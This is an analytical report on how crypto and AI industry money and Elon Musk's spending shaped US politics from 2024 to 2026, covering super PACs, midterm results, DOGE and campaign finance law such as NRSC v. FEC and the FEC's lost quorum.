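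The law had other causes. The House had passed a broader crypto bill with 71 Democratic votes in May 2024, before the general election. Fairshake had already spent money by then, but the bipartisan work that *Fortune* describes began before Fairshake existed. In May 2025 Senate Democrats, including some who had supported the law in committee, blocked its passage until they won changes, so the industry's money did not guarantee their votes.

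Trump's position may have mattered most. He had called bitcoin a scam in 2021, but in July 2024 he promised to make the United States the "crypto capital of the planet". His family's company launched a stablecoin in March 2025, which gave him a personal financial interest in the law. Crypto executives had also contributed to his campaign, so he may have changed his mind partly because of the industry's money. With a supportive president and a Republican Congress, some stablecoin law would probably have passed without Fairshake. The super PAC may have helped it pass sooner or with more Democratic votes.

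### Elon Musk in 2024

Musk gained more direct power in less time. His super PAC, America PAC, registered in May 2024, and he endorsed Trump on 13 July. He spent about $290 million on the elections, most of it through America PAC, which paid canvassers in swing states and gave $1 million a day to voters who had signed its petition. Trump won on 5 November, and the next day Musk joined Trump's phone call with President Zelensky of Ukraine. A week after the election, Trump said that Musk would help lead a Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Trump created it by executive order on 20 January 2025, six months after Musk's endorsement.

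DOGE was a small office, but its staff gained access to the government's payment and personnel systems. Musk used DOGE to push for rapid cuts. The most drastic was at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. In early February he said he and Trump were shutting the agency down. By March the administration had cancelled more than four-fifths of its programmes, and on 1 July the State Department took over what remained.

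The legal power to make these decisions belonged to the president and agency heads, not to Musk. Trump had frozen most foreign aid on his first day in office, and many Republicans had long wanted to cut it. Musk probably made the cuts faster and deeper than they would otherwise have been. In March, after cabinet members complained, Trump told them that they, not Musk, would decide whom to dismiss.

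Musk also failed to get several things he wanted. He had talked of saving $2 trillion, but total federal spending rose in 2025. In April the conservative judge he supported for the Wisconsin Supreme Court lost by 10 points, despite more than $20 million from Musk and groups he funded. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that he said the next month he would do "a lot less" political spending.

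Musk left the government on 30 May, as his temporary appointment was running out. The next day Trump withdrew the nomination of Jared Isaacman, an ally of Musk, to lead NASA. Musk then attacked Trump's main tax and spending bill, which he said would increase the national debt, and Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. The bill became law on 4 July and ended the tax credit for buyers of electric cars, including Teslas. The two men later repaired their relationship. Trump nominated Isaacman again in November, and Musk spent even more on Republicans in 2026.

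It is unclear how much of Musk's access came from his money. Trump won all seven swing states, and researchers cannot tell whether he would have lost any of them without America PAC. Timothy Mellon, an heir to a banking fortune, gave $150 million to Trump's main super PAC and received no government role, though he may not have wanted one. Musk also had X, a huge public following and a record of cutting costs at his companies, so another AI billionaire who spent $290 million could not count on getting the same job.

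### Cost, lag and durability

The costs in the table are only rough guides, because the cases began under different conditions and nobody has a full account of the spending.

| Case | Money committed | Time to first effect | What has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch network | Nearly $300 million in pledges in 2014 alone | Seven years from AFP's launch to the union laws of 2011 | Weaker public-sector unions in several states |
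| Conservative legal movement | Tens of millions of dollars at first, much more later | Changes in judges' rulings after a two-week course; nearly 50 years to *Dobbs* | Judges appointed for life and the precedents they set |
| AI-policy fellowships | Nearly $3 million for the first group | About a year to place staff; no measured effect on policy | Trained staff, but Biden's order is gone |
| Crypto | At least $120 million in 2024 | About two years to the GENIUS Act | A federal law |
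| Musk | About $290 million | Six months from endorsement to a government role | The closure of USAID |

Musk spent about as much in one campaign as the Koch donors pledged in one year, and he got results much sooner. But his power depended on Trump's goodwill and lasted little more than four months. The Koch donors could lose an ally and still have staff in 34 states. Crypto companies gained a statute that will stand unless a future Congress repeals it. Their victory over Brown was less lasting, because he won Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026.

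The lags also depend on what each donor had to work with. Musk could join a presidential campaign already under way, while the Kochs had to build AFP state by state. Tennessee's Medicaid fight suggests that a new donor could save years by funding an existing organisation whose leaders shared the donor's aims.

Musk's most lasting achievement was helping to close USAID. A later president who wanted to rebuild the agency would need new money from Congress, thousands of new staff and the trust of partners abroad, and getting these would take far longer than the five months it took to dismantle it.

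## The 2026 US midterms: AI money and Elon Musk's spending

Fairshake's success in 2024 gave AI investors and executives a model to copy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes their plan to use a new super PAC to fill Congress with allies who support lighter regulation. A rival network with its own AI donors soon formed to oppose it in the 2026 midterms. Musk, acting separately, spent about four times as much as the two networks combined.

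### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, the larger and older network, launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, co-founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network favors light regulation and one national AI standard in place of separate state laws. One of its committees, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. Duong (2026) found that Leading the Future and Fairshake, both funded by Andreessen Horowitz, had spent on a handful of the same races.

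Public First, which wants stricter rules for AI, launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. It too has a committee for each party: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and Defending Our Values for Republicans. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million.

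Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections, so Anthropic did not pay directly for Public First's campaign advertisements. The gift could still have helped fund them indirectly by covering policy work that the nonprofit would otherwise have paid for with other donations, but nobody has shown that this happened.

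Several smaller groups were also active. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, started in June 2026 to oppose industry-backed candidates. Building the Future, a super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, promotes data centres. Meta and Google concentrated on state-level races. By August, AI companies and groups had put more than $20 million into those races, mostly from those two companies, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

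### Why the totals differ

Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White, counted $79 million of spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit reports at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, by that group's own count. Those two figures alone add up to more than $117 million.

The lower total seems to cover only spending for or against candidates for Congress. On that measure, Leading the Future spent $27.4 million in the primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and about $10 million in the general election, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That leaves about $17 million of its $54 million outside that count, including more than $2 million for advertisements in the race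 for governor of Florida.

The gap is larger for Public First. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, so Public First's share was about $23 million. It spent little in the general election, which leaves around $40 million unexplained. Issue advertising, state campaigns, transfers to other committees and running costs may account for most of it. Public First also has a reason to report a high total, since it wants politicians to take it seriously.

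Other published totals are lower because they stop earlier. OpenSecrets had counted $43.3 million by late June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), and Tech Influence Watch had counted $55.5 million by mid-August.

Claims about fundraising were larger than any of these totals. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that in April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million, so the election figures don't account for almost half of the announced sum. Some of it may have gone to affiliated groups, and some may have been pledges that donors never paid, such as Brockman's second $25 million. A politician deciding in April whether to support a strict AI bill would have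 known only about the $140 million.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The networks' biggest fight was over the Democratic nomination for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assembly member and one of the candidates, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that sets safety requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race in total, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, ten months after Leading the Future launched.

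Leading the Future's spending could easily have decided the result if it had gone unopposed. A critic of the network told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores came within a few thousand votes of winning. If he lost by 5,000 votes, the ads against him needed to shift the margin by only one vote for every $1,620 spent to decide the result. Sides and colleagues estimate that a vote costs $365 even in presidential races, where persuasion is hardest.

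But Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival. If the two sides' money was equally effective, AI spending overall helped Bores, and he would have lost by more without it. It could have hurt him only if attacks on him were far more effective per dollar than praise. The critic also argued that the campaign helped Bores because voters reacted against the industry's attacks. No one can separate these effects using a single race.

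Leading the Future gained little on policy from the defeat of a candidate who had written a state AI law, because the winner, Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Two other candidates who had written state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats in November with Public First's help.

Leading the Future may have cared more about the effect on other politicians, as Fairshake probably did when it attacked Katie Porter. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who told WIRED that the network had tried to scare lawmakers away from AI safety altogether. Haworth's group campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies. Such an effect would be difficult to see, because a lawmaker who quietly drops a bill leaves no record of the reason.

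The attacks also gave Bores and his cause publicity. He said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that his defeat mobilised supporters of AI safety. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia refused to drop his AI transparency bill under White House pressure and still won his state senate race.

### Other primaries

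Leading the Future preferred primaries because it thought its money could do more there to make candidates known and shape their positions on AI. This fits Kalla and Broockman's results for primaries. In Texas, for example, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, the former chief lawyer for Musk's super PAC. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the spending helped him win the Republican nomination for an open House seat. He had the nomination by the end of March, about seven months after Leading the Future launched.

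Public First spent more than $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. She narrowly defeated a progressive challenger in March. The money could have decided the race, though Foushee also had the advantages of an incumbent.

AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on Illinois's Democratic primaries and mostly lost, according to Brown's *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (2026). The largest loss was the $10.3 million that crypto groups spent opposing Juliana Stratton, who won the Senate nomination and then the seat.

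### The general election

Both networks were much less active in the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had $34 million in cash across its network but had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The final share for contested races was probably a little higher than 5%, because some money went to them in the last weeks.

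Most of that late money went to South Carolina, where American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her 51.1% to 46.7%. Other AI money went to several close races. The table includes money that groups spent on the same candidates in the primaries.

| Race | AI groups' main spending | Result |
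|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (Leading the Future and Building the Future) | Graham lost |
| Florida, 25th District | About $0.3 million for Jared Moskowitz (Leading the Future); $0.9 million for Scott Singer (Public First) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana, 1st District | $0.6 million for Aaron Flint (Leading the Future) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $0.5 million for Laurie Buckhout (Leading the Future); $0.6 million against her (Guardrails Alliance) | Buckhout lost |
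| Colorado, 8th District | $0.6 million against Gabe Evans (Public First) | Evans lost to Rutinel |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $1.0 million for Rhett Marques (Public First) | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $0.3 million for Pete Ricketts (Public First) | Ricketts won |

Graham, Singer, Flint, Buckhout, Evans, Marques and Ricketts are all Republicans, and only Ricketts won. A candidate's party predicts the results in the table much better than which AI network supported the candidate.

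The networks' records look better across all their races. Days after the election, NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, with two races undecided, as had 10 of Public First's 17. One undecided race was for the Senate in Mississippi, where Leading the Future backed the Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith. Democrats had at least 54 Senate seats when only Mississippi and Alaska remained, and they finished with 56, which implies that Hyde-Smith lost. Leading the Future's total is therefore 41 or 42 wins out of 48.

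### What a win rate measures

A super PAC can have an excellent record without influencing any election if it backs candidates who would have won anyway. The clearest evidence comes from crypto groups such as Fairshake, whose spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

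Many of the sums spent on favourites were small. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) found that crypto super PACs spent almost identical amounts, about $150,000, on each of 26 seats. The median amount per seat fell from $817,000 in 2024 to $367,000 in 2026, although total crypto spending rose.

A fair test compares the record with the number of wins to expect if the money had no effect:

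expected wins = (favourites × their chance of winning) + (close races × 0.5)

The table assumes that favourites win 98% of the time. The number of favourites for Fairshake comes from White's count. The numbers for the two AI networks are invented, to show how easily a mix of safe and close races could produce their results.

| Network | Favourites | Close races | Expected wins with no effect | Actual wins |
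|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | 74 | 18 | 81.5 | 84 |
| Leading the Future | 38 (invented) | 10 (invented) | 42.2 | 41 or 42 |
| Public First | 4 (invented) | 13 (invented) | 10.4 | 10 |

Leading the Future had a win rate of at least 85% and Public First had one of 59%, but neither group's spending may have changed any results. The gap may only reflect that Public First backed more candidates who were at risk of losing.

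The same calculation can't prove that the money failed. Luck alone would produce between 5 and 13 wins in 18 even races about 97% of the time. If Fairshake's spending had raised its candidates' chances in those races from 50% to 60%, their expected number of wins would have risen from 9 to 10.8. They actually won 10. Win counts from one election are too crude to detect an effect of that size, even though it would be very valuable to a donor.

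### Winners who disagree with their backers

Even when a super PAC's candidate wins, the donors may not get the policy they want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. Donalds then endorsed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders oppose. As governor, he can do more to advance such rules than most members of Congress could.

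Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat running for Congress and one of the Leading the Future network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat also running for Congress, received nearly $600,000 in support from the network. His position was closer to the network's, and he stressed innovation and competitiveness. But Leading the Future chooses candidates partly for their views, so Panetta might have said the same without its money.

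Supporting both parties means the network has to accept some candidates who agree with only part of its programme. It may consider this worthwhile if it gains access to them. A member of Congress who favours some regulation might still take a call from a group that helped in the campaign, and agree to change one clause of a bill.

### Musk's spending and the defeat in Texas

Musk spent far more. Mesa puts his spending at $445.6 million up to 14 October, including money from a nonprofit he controls. El Cronista (2026) reports an estimate of $474 million, which also draws on state campaign finance filings and tax records. Both figures are probably too low, because the federal records stop in mid-October and omit gifts to dark-money groups. Schleifer calls Musk's spending the most by any non-candidate in an election cycle up to that point (*How Elon Musk frittered away nearly US$500 million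 on the midterms*).

Musk gave about $216 million of the $474 million to America PAC, his own super PAC. He gave $168 million to the Senate Leadership Fund and $30 million to its House counterpart, the Congressional Leadership Fund. Other federal groups and candidates received about $44 million, and about $16 million went to efforts in three states.

Almost half of Musk's midterm spending went to Texas, where he spent about $212 million supporting Ken Paxton for the Senate. Paxton lost to the Democrat James Talarico by 55.1% to 43%, with about 97% of the vote counted. Governor Greg Abbott, who had received $5 million directly from Musk, also lost. Outside Texas, America PAC's largest Senate spending was in Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, and Democrats won all four seats.

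Musk or groups he funded supported candidates in 106 House and Senate races. By the morning after the election, 44 of these candidates had lost and at least 19 had won. More than 40 races were still undecided, so these numbers do not give a reliable win rate.

Musk also backed a losing candidate in his own party's primary. In January he gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting Nate Morris for the Senate in Kentucky, but Andy Barr, whom crypto groups supported, won the Republican nomination and then the seat.

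### Crypto's second campaign against Sherrod Brown

Fairshake spent $166 million in the 2026 cycle, according to NDTV Profit. White counts $154.5 million and says about half of it supported losing candidates. The largest sum went to Ohio, where crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. Brown won. He had lost his previous seat two years earlier, in a race on which the crypto industry spent $40 million.

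Brown ran twice in the same state, so his races roughly resemble the rematches that Levitt studied. Crypto groups spent 60% more the second time and got a worse result. Brown's opponent and the national mood had both changed, so the comparison doesn't show that the money had no effect. At Sides and colleagues' figure of $200 per vote, $64 million would have won 320,000 votes for the Republican, Jon Husted, and Brown might have won by more without that spending.

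Crypto's record in primaries was better. White reports that the industry's super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, including $30.8 million supporting winners. In the general election, Fairshake lost three of its four competitive races. It won only in Nebraska, where it spent almost $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent challenging Pete Ricketts.

### How far the results show that money failed

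The simplest explanation for most of the defeats is the national swing to the Democrats. The New Republic's *The Democrats Never Needed a Liberal Joe Rogan* describes their margin as the largest for either party in decades. The political scientist Jake Grumbach argued in an interview in The New Republic's *Transcript* that a party's candidates now gain or lose support together across the country. Crypto groups had put $125.5 million behind Republicans and $45 million behind Democrats, and Musk had backed only Republicans.

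Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, and Graham lost it by 4.4, a swing of more than 22 points. At $200 per vote, the $4.8 million spent to support her would have won about 24,000 votes. If two million people voted, this would have added 1.2 points to her share and cut Andrews's lead by 2.4 points, and she would still have lost. Her defeat is therefore what earlier research would predict even if the advertising worked as well as usual.

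A better test would compare Republicans who received AI or Musk money with similar Republicans who did not. If support for both groups fell equally, the money probably had little effect. The comparison would also need to account for outside groups' tendency to fund candidates who are already struggling.

Musk also spent money on the kind of race in which Kalla and Broockman found the least persuasion. Most of his Texas spending came in the last few months of a high-profile Senate race between candidates with clear party labels.

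Talarico raised $64 million in the third quarter, compared with Paxton's $18 million, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman directed another $16.5 million to supporting him. Advertising in the race passed $500 million, including about $239 million from outside groups supporting Paxton. Stations must charge candidates their lowest rates in the weeks before an election, but they can charge super PACs more. Talarico's campaign could therefore buy more airtime per dollar than super PACs spending Musk's money.

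Musk's spending may have helped Talarico by giving him a target. Talarico told voters that Musk was "trying to buy Texas", and Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, made similar attacks. If these attacks raised money or turnout for the Democrats, Musk's spending could have hurt his own side overall. But Mesa reports that Talarico's campaign did not set out to run against Musk, because many voters still admired him as an entrepreneur.

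Some claims that this spending failed depend on how people count the results. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the day after the election. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. More than $64 million of the losing-side spending was in Ohio. Outside Ohio, the groups spent more than twice as much on winners as on losers.

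Adding up all AI money is also misleading because the money serves different purposes. When Leading the Future and Public First support opposing candidates, as in New York's 12th District and Florida's 25th, one of them has to lose. Carson called the results a "crushing blow" to opponents of regulation, but his network also lost in several of the same close races. The national swing may explain its wins with Democrats such as Rutinel as much as it explains its losses with Republicans.

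### What members of Congress may have learned

Election results can't show whether money changed the behaviour of the people who won. Leading the Future supported 41 or 42 of the new Congress's 535 members, or about 8%. If even a few of them help weaken or delay an AI bill, the network could get a good return on its $54 million. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, hinted at this after the election when he said AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

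But members also have to fear the candidates' fate in November. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members would be more afraid of voters who want regulation than of pro-AI spending. White makes a similar argument about Fairshake, whose power in Congress came partly from its reputation for defeating its opponents. Brown's return to the Senate weakens that reputation. Both networks can raise more money, so the threat Chamon and Kaplan describe still exists, but fewer politicians may believe that the spending would end their careers.

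Spending on the losing side can also reduce a donor's influence. From January 2027 Democrats will run the congressional committees that can call hearings and issue subpoenas, and some have said they will investigate Musk's work at DOGE and his companies' federal contracts. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need to plant new forests. Democrats had objected to Musk's role in government before he spent anything on the midterms, so they might have investigated him anyway. But his spending gave them another reason, and the candidate he spent the most on will not be in the Senate to defend him.

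## Legal limits on spending, lobbying and media ownership

Elon Musk legally spent about $212 million supporting Ken Paxton's Senate campaign, but US law let him give the campaign itself only $7,000. The Supreme Court accepts limits on gifts to candidates because a large gift could be a bribe, but it treats independent spending as free speech. To see what these rules allow, suppose the American founder of a large AI company has $50 million for politics and her company has another $50 million.

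### The founder's own money

The founder may give a candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election. The Supreme Court upheld limits of this kind in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) it struck down a separate limit on each donor's total giving, so she may support as many candidates as she likes. But giving $7,000 to one candidate in each of the 470 House and Senate races of 2026 would cost her only $3.3 million.

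She can spend the rest independently, because *Buckley* also struck down limits on independent expenditures. She may buy $50 million of advertisements herself, but if she plans them with a candidate, the money legally counts as a contribution and the $3,500 limit applies. She can also give the whole sum to a super PAC. A federal appeals court allowed this in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* in March 2010, reasoning that gifts to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt a candidate.

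Candidates and super PACs can still work together in some ways. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, allowed outside groups to plan door-to-door canvassing with campaigns. Musk's America PAC then did much of the canvassing for Donald Trump.

A super PAC can time its spending so that voters don't learn who its donors are until after they vote. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes a group called Lead Left, which spent more than $2.4 million on advertisements in Democratic primaries and did not have to reveal its funders until the primaries were over. The center, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, accepts that this timing is legal. A founder who wants to stay anonymous for longer can give to a dark-money nonprofit, which may spend on elections as long as politics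 is not its main activity.

### The company's money

Congress banned companies from giving to federal candidates in 1907. A company may run a PAC, but the money must come from voluntary gifts by its staff and shareholders, and the PAC may give a candidate no more than $5,000 per election. Since 2010, the rulings in *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow* have let companies spend unlimited sums independently of candidates or give them to super PACs. Public Citizen counted $517 million of reported corporate spending on the 2026 midterms before the campaign was over, including $60 million from large technology and AI companies. The previous record was $461 million in 2024.

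A company with a federal contract may not contribute to a super PAC from the start of negotiations until the work is finished. The ban could affect most large AI companies, because they sell to the government. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI agreed to give government buyers half off some ChatGPT charges until the end of 2028, according to Bot Mutiny. But the ban applies only to the company that holds the contract, so its founder and employees can still give their own money.

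Foreign nationals other than permanent residents may not contribute or make independent expenditures in any American election. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor in TikTok's American business, therefore can't give to a super PAC. An American company in which MGX owns shares can give if the money comes from American operations and no foreign national takes part in the decision.

The law also forbids making political contributions in another person's name. Law & Crime's *Foreign billionaire used illegal 'straw donor' scheme to purchase pardon, complaint says* reports an allegation that a Venezuelan banker gave $3.5 million through his daughter to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Trump pardoned the banker in January 2026. The daughter's only earlier federal contribution on record was $20, which is a reason to investigate but does not prove where the money came from.

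### Lobbying and bribery

No law limits how much the company may spend on lobbying, because the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. The company must register and report under the Lobbying Disclosure Act once its spending passes a low threshold. It can hire former members of Congress, but they may not lobby their old colleagues for one year after leaving the House or two years after leaving the Senate. Many advise clients during that period without contacting officials.

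To prove bribery, prosecutors must show that a payment was made in exchange for an official act. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled that arranging a meeting or calling another official is not in itself an official act, so a donor who gets only access has usually not broken bribery law. A super PAC also does not commit bribery by announcing that it will oppose supporters of strict AI laws, a tactic close to the threat in Chamon and Kaplan's theory.

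### *NRSC v. FEC*

The largest change to these rules in 2026 was the end of federal limits on what political parties spend in coordination with their candidates. Parties could already spend unlimited sums independently. Under the 2026 limits, a national party could spend between $65,300 and $130,600 with a House candidate and up to about $4.1 million with a Senate candidate, depending on the state. Republican committees and JD Vance, then a Senate candidate, challenged the limits in 2022. The US Supreme Court struck them down by six votes to three on 30 June 2026 in *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al. v. Federal Election Commission et al* (2026).

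Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion starts from the rule that Congress may restrict campaign money only to prevent quid pro quo corruption (money in exchange for official acts) or its appearance. Congress may not restrict it merely because donors gain influence, gratitude or access. The limits on coordinated spending could therefore survive only if they were needed to stop donors from using a party to evade the $3,500 limit.

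Kavanaugh concluded that other rules already did this. If a donor tells a party to spend a gift on a particular candidate, the law counts it as a gift to that candidate. Parties must also publish what they receive and spend. He added that most states let parties coordinate freely with candidates for state office, and that nobody had shown that this led to corruption.

Justice Elena Kagan replied in her dissent that donors don't need to give instructions. A candidate can set up a joint fund with the national party and 50 state parties, and a donor can write it a single cheque for:

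(50 × $10,000) + $44,300 + $7,000 = $551,300

The fund divides the money among its members within the legal limits. Most state parties then pass their shares to the national party, often within a day or two. Before the ruling, the national party could use only a little of this money to pay the candidate's bills, but now it can pay all of them. The donor and the candidate both know who gave the money and whom it helped.

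The two sides agree that the government may stop donors from evading the $3,500 limit, but disagree about what counts as evasion. Kavanaugh argues that a party's freedom to spend the money elsewhere breaks the link between donor and candidate, even if the donor expects the money to help that candidate. Kagan's account of how the joint funds work suggests that parties have little of that freedom in practice. The lack of proven corruption in the states weakly supports the majority, since people who trade money for favours try to hide it.

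The ruling left the limits on contributions from individuals and PACs unchanged, as the law firm Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination between Political Parties* points out. The ruling also did not address the rule that stops super PACs from coordinating with candidates. Kagan warned that anyone who had followed the court's recent decisions might expect a challenge to that rule too.

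Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, expect that donors may now find national parties more attractive. The difference is small for a founder with a $50 million budget, because the party limits allow her to give only $551,300 per calendar year, about 1% of that budget. Over a two-year election cycle, she could give about $1.1 million this way.

The ruling may matter more for AI companies' employees. If 100 newly rich employees each gave $551,300, the party would receive $55 million, about as much as Leading the Future spent on the midterms. The party could plan every advertisement with the candidate, which a super PAC is not allowed to do.

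### Maine's cap on donations to super PACs

In November 2024 nearly three-quarters of Maine's voters approved a limit of $5,000 a year on donations to super PACs in state elections. Supporters of the limit argue that *SpeechNow* was wrong, because a politician could promise a favour in return for a gift to a super PAC just as easily as for a gift to a campaign. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on whether donations to super PACs can be limited. In July 2025 a federal magistrate judge blocked the law as a violation of free speech, and its defenders appealed.

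*NRSC v. FEC* makes Maine's cap on donations to super PACs harder to defend. Maine bases its argument on quid pro quo corruption, the only kind the court accepts as a reason for limits. But the majority held that the risk of such corruption is lower when money passes through an independent organisation before it helps a candidate, and it demanded evidence of actual corruption. If Maine's cap survived and other states copied it, an AI founder could give less to a state super PAC than she can now give to a national party.

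### A regulator without a quorum

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) can't punish anyone who breaks federal campaign finance rules. It needs four of its six members to act, and it has lacked them since May 2025. By December 2026 it had two members and more than 300 unresolved cases, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*. The five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties in court was approaching in 95 of those cases.

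Federal Election Commission (FEC) staff can still publish financial reports and accept complaints. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the* (2026) reports that they cannot open investigations, impose fines or issue formal advice. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now leads Campaign Legal Center, told CBS that campaigns were testing the limits more than they otherwise would.

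The FEC was a weak deterrent even before it lost its quorum. In the preceding 12 months, it closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. The average was less than $6,000 per case, which a super PAC with $50 million could treat as a minor expense.

Trump nominated two Republicans to the FEC in February 2026, but the Senate had not held a hearing for either by October. If the Senate confirmed both, the commission would have exactly four members. Because enforcement also needs four votes, both Democrats and both Republicans would have to agree on every penalty.

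The president may also be able to dismiss FEC commissioners. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he may remove the leaders of independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. It is unclear whether the ruling applies to the FEC, according to the election-law scholar Rick Hasen, quoted in Votebeat's *Trump fires all Election Assistance Commission members, leaving agency unable to act* (2026). Commissioners who could lose their jobs might hesitate to investigate the president's largest supporters.

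In September 2026 Trump told reporters that the money held by the super PAC MAGA Inc., more than $400 million, was "my money that I control". Federal law bars officeholders from controlling super PACs, and Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint based on his remarks. MAGA Inc. denies any wrongdoing. If Trump controls it, an AI founder could give $50 million to a committee run by a sitting president, the kind of gift that contribution limits are meant to prevent.

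Private groups can sometimes enforce the law themselves. If the FEC fails to act on a complaint, the group that filed it can ask a court to declare the failure unlawful. If the court does so and the FEC still does nothing, the group may sue the alleged offender. But the federal appeals court in Washington heard arguments in February 2025 on how far judges may review the FEC's decisions not to enforce the law, and it had not ruled by July 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Happened to End Citizens United PAC v. FEC?* (2026). The Justice Department can prosecute deliberate violations, though its leaders answer to the president.

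### Leading the Future's Delaware companies

A complaint about AI money remains unresolved because the FEC is unable to act. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) summarises the complaint, which the group filed on 5 May against Leading the Future's two committees, Think Big and American Mission. The group accuses the committees of hiding which firms they pay, not who funds them.

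Think Big reported paying 96.8% of its spending, more than $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission paid 94.4%, more than $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

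Campaign Legal Center argues that two unknown new companies could not have supplied everything from advertisements to consulting, and that established firms must have done the work. Those firms might have wanted to avoid being linked to opponents of AI regulation. They might also have wanted to hide their work for Leading the Future because it supports both parties, and political consultants tend to work for only one.

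The inference is plausible, but an independent agency may legally subcontract some of its work. An investigator would have to find out whether Lantern and Summit Ridge were real businesses or existed only to hide the other firms' names. In 2022 FEC commissioners split over a similar complaint about Trump's 2020 campaign, so even a full commission might not have reached a decision.

By late October 2026 Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through the two companies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an investigation by The Intercept. The summary lists $17.4 million for American Mission and $21.3 million for Think Big. The Think Big figure matches Sledge's total for both AI networks' spending on Alex Bores's race, so it may be a mistake. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions but had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. Neither the FEC nor a court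 has found that it broke the law.

### Buying a broadcaster, a newspaper or a platform

The founder would face stricter rules if she bought television stations. In 2004, Congress barred any one company's stations from reaching more than 39% of American households with television. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, began reconsidering this limit in 2025. The limit would not stop her from buying a cable news channel, because it applies only to stations. She could also buy any number of newspapers, since the FCC has abolished its rule against owning a newspaper and a television station in the same city.

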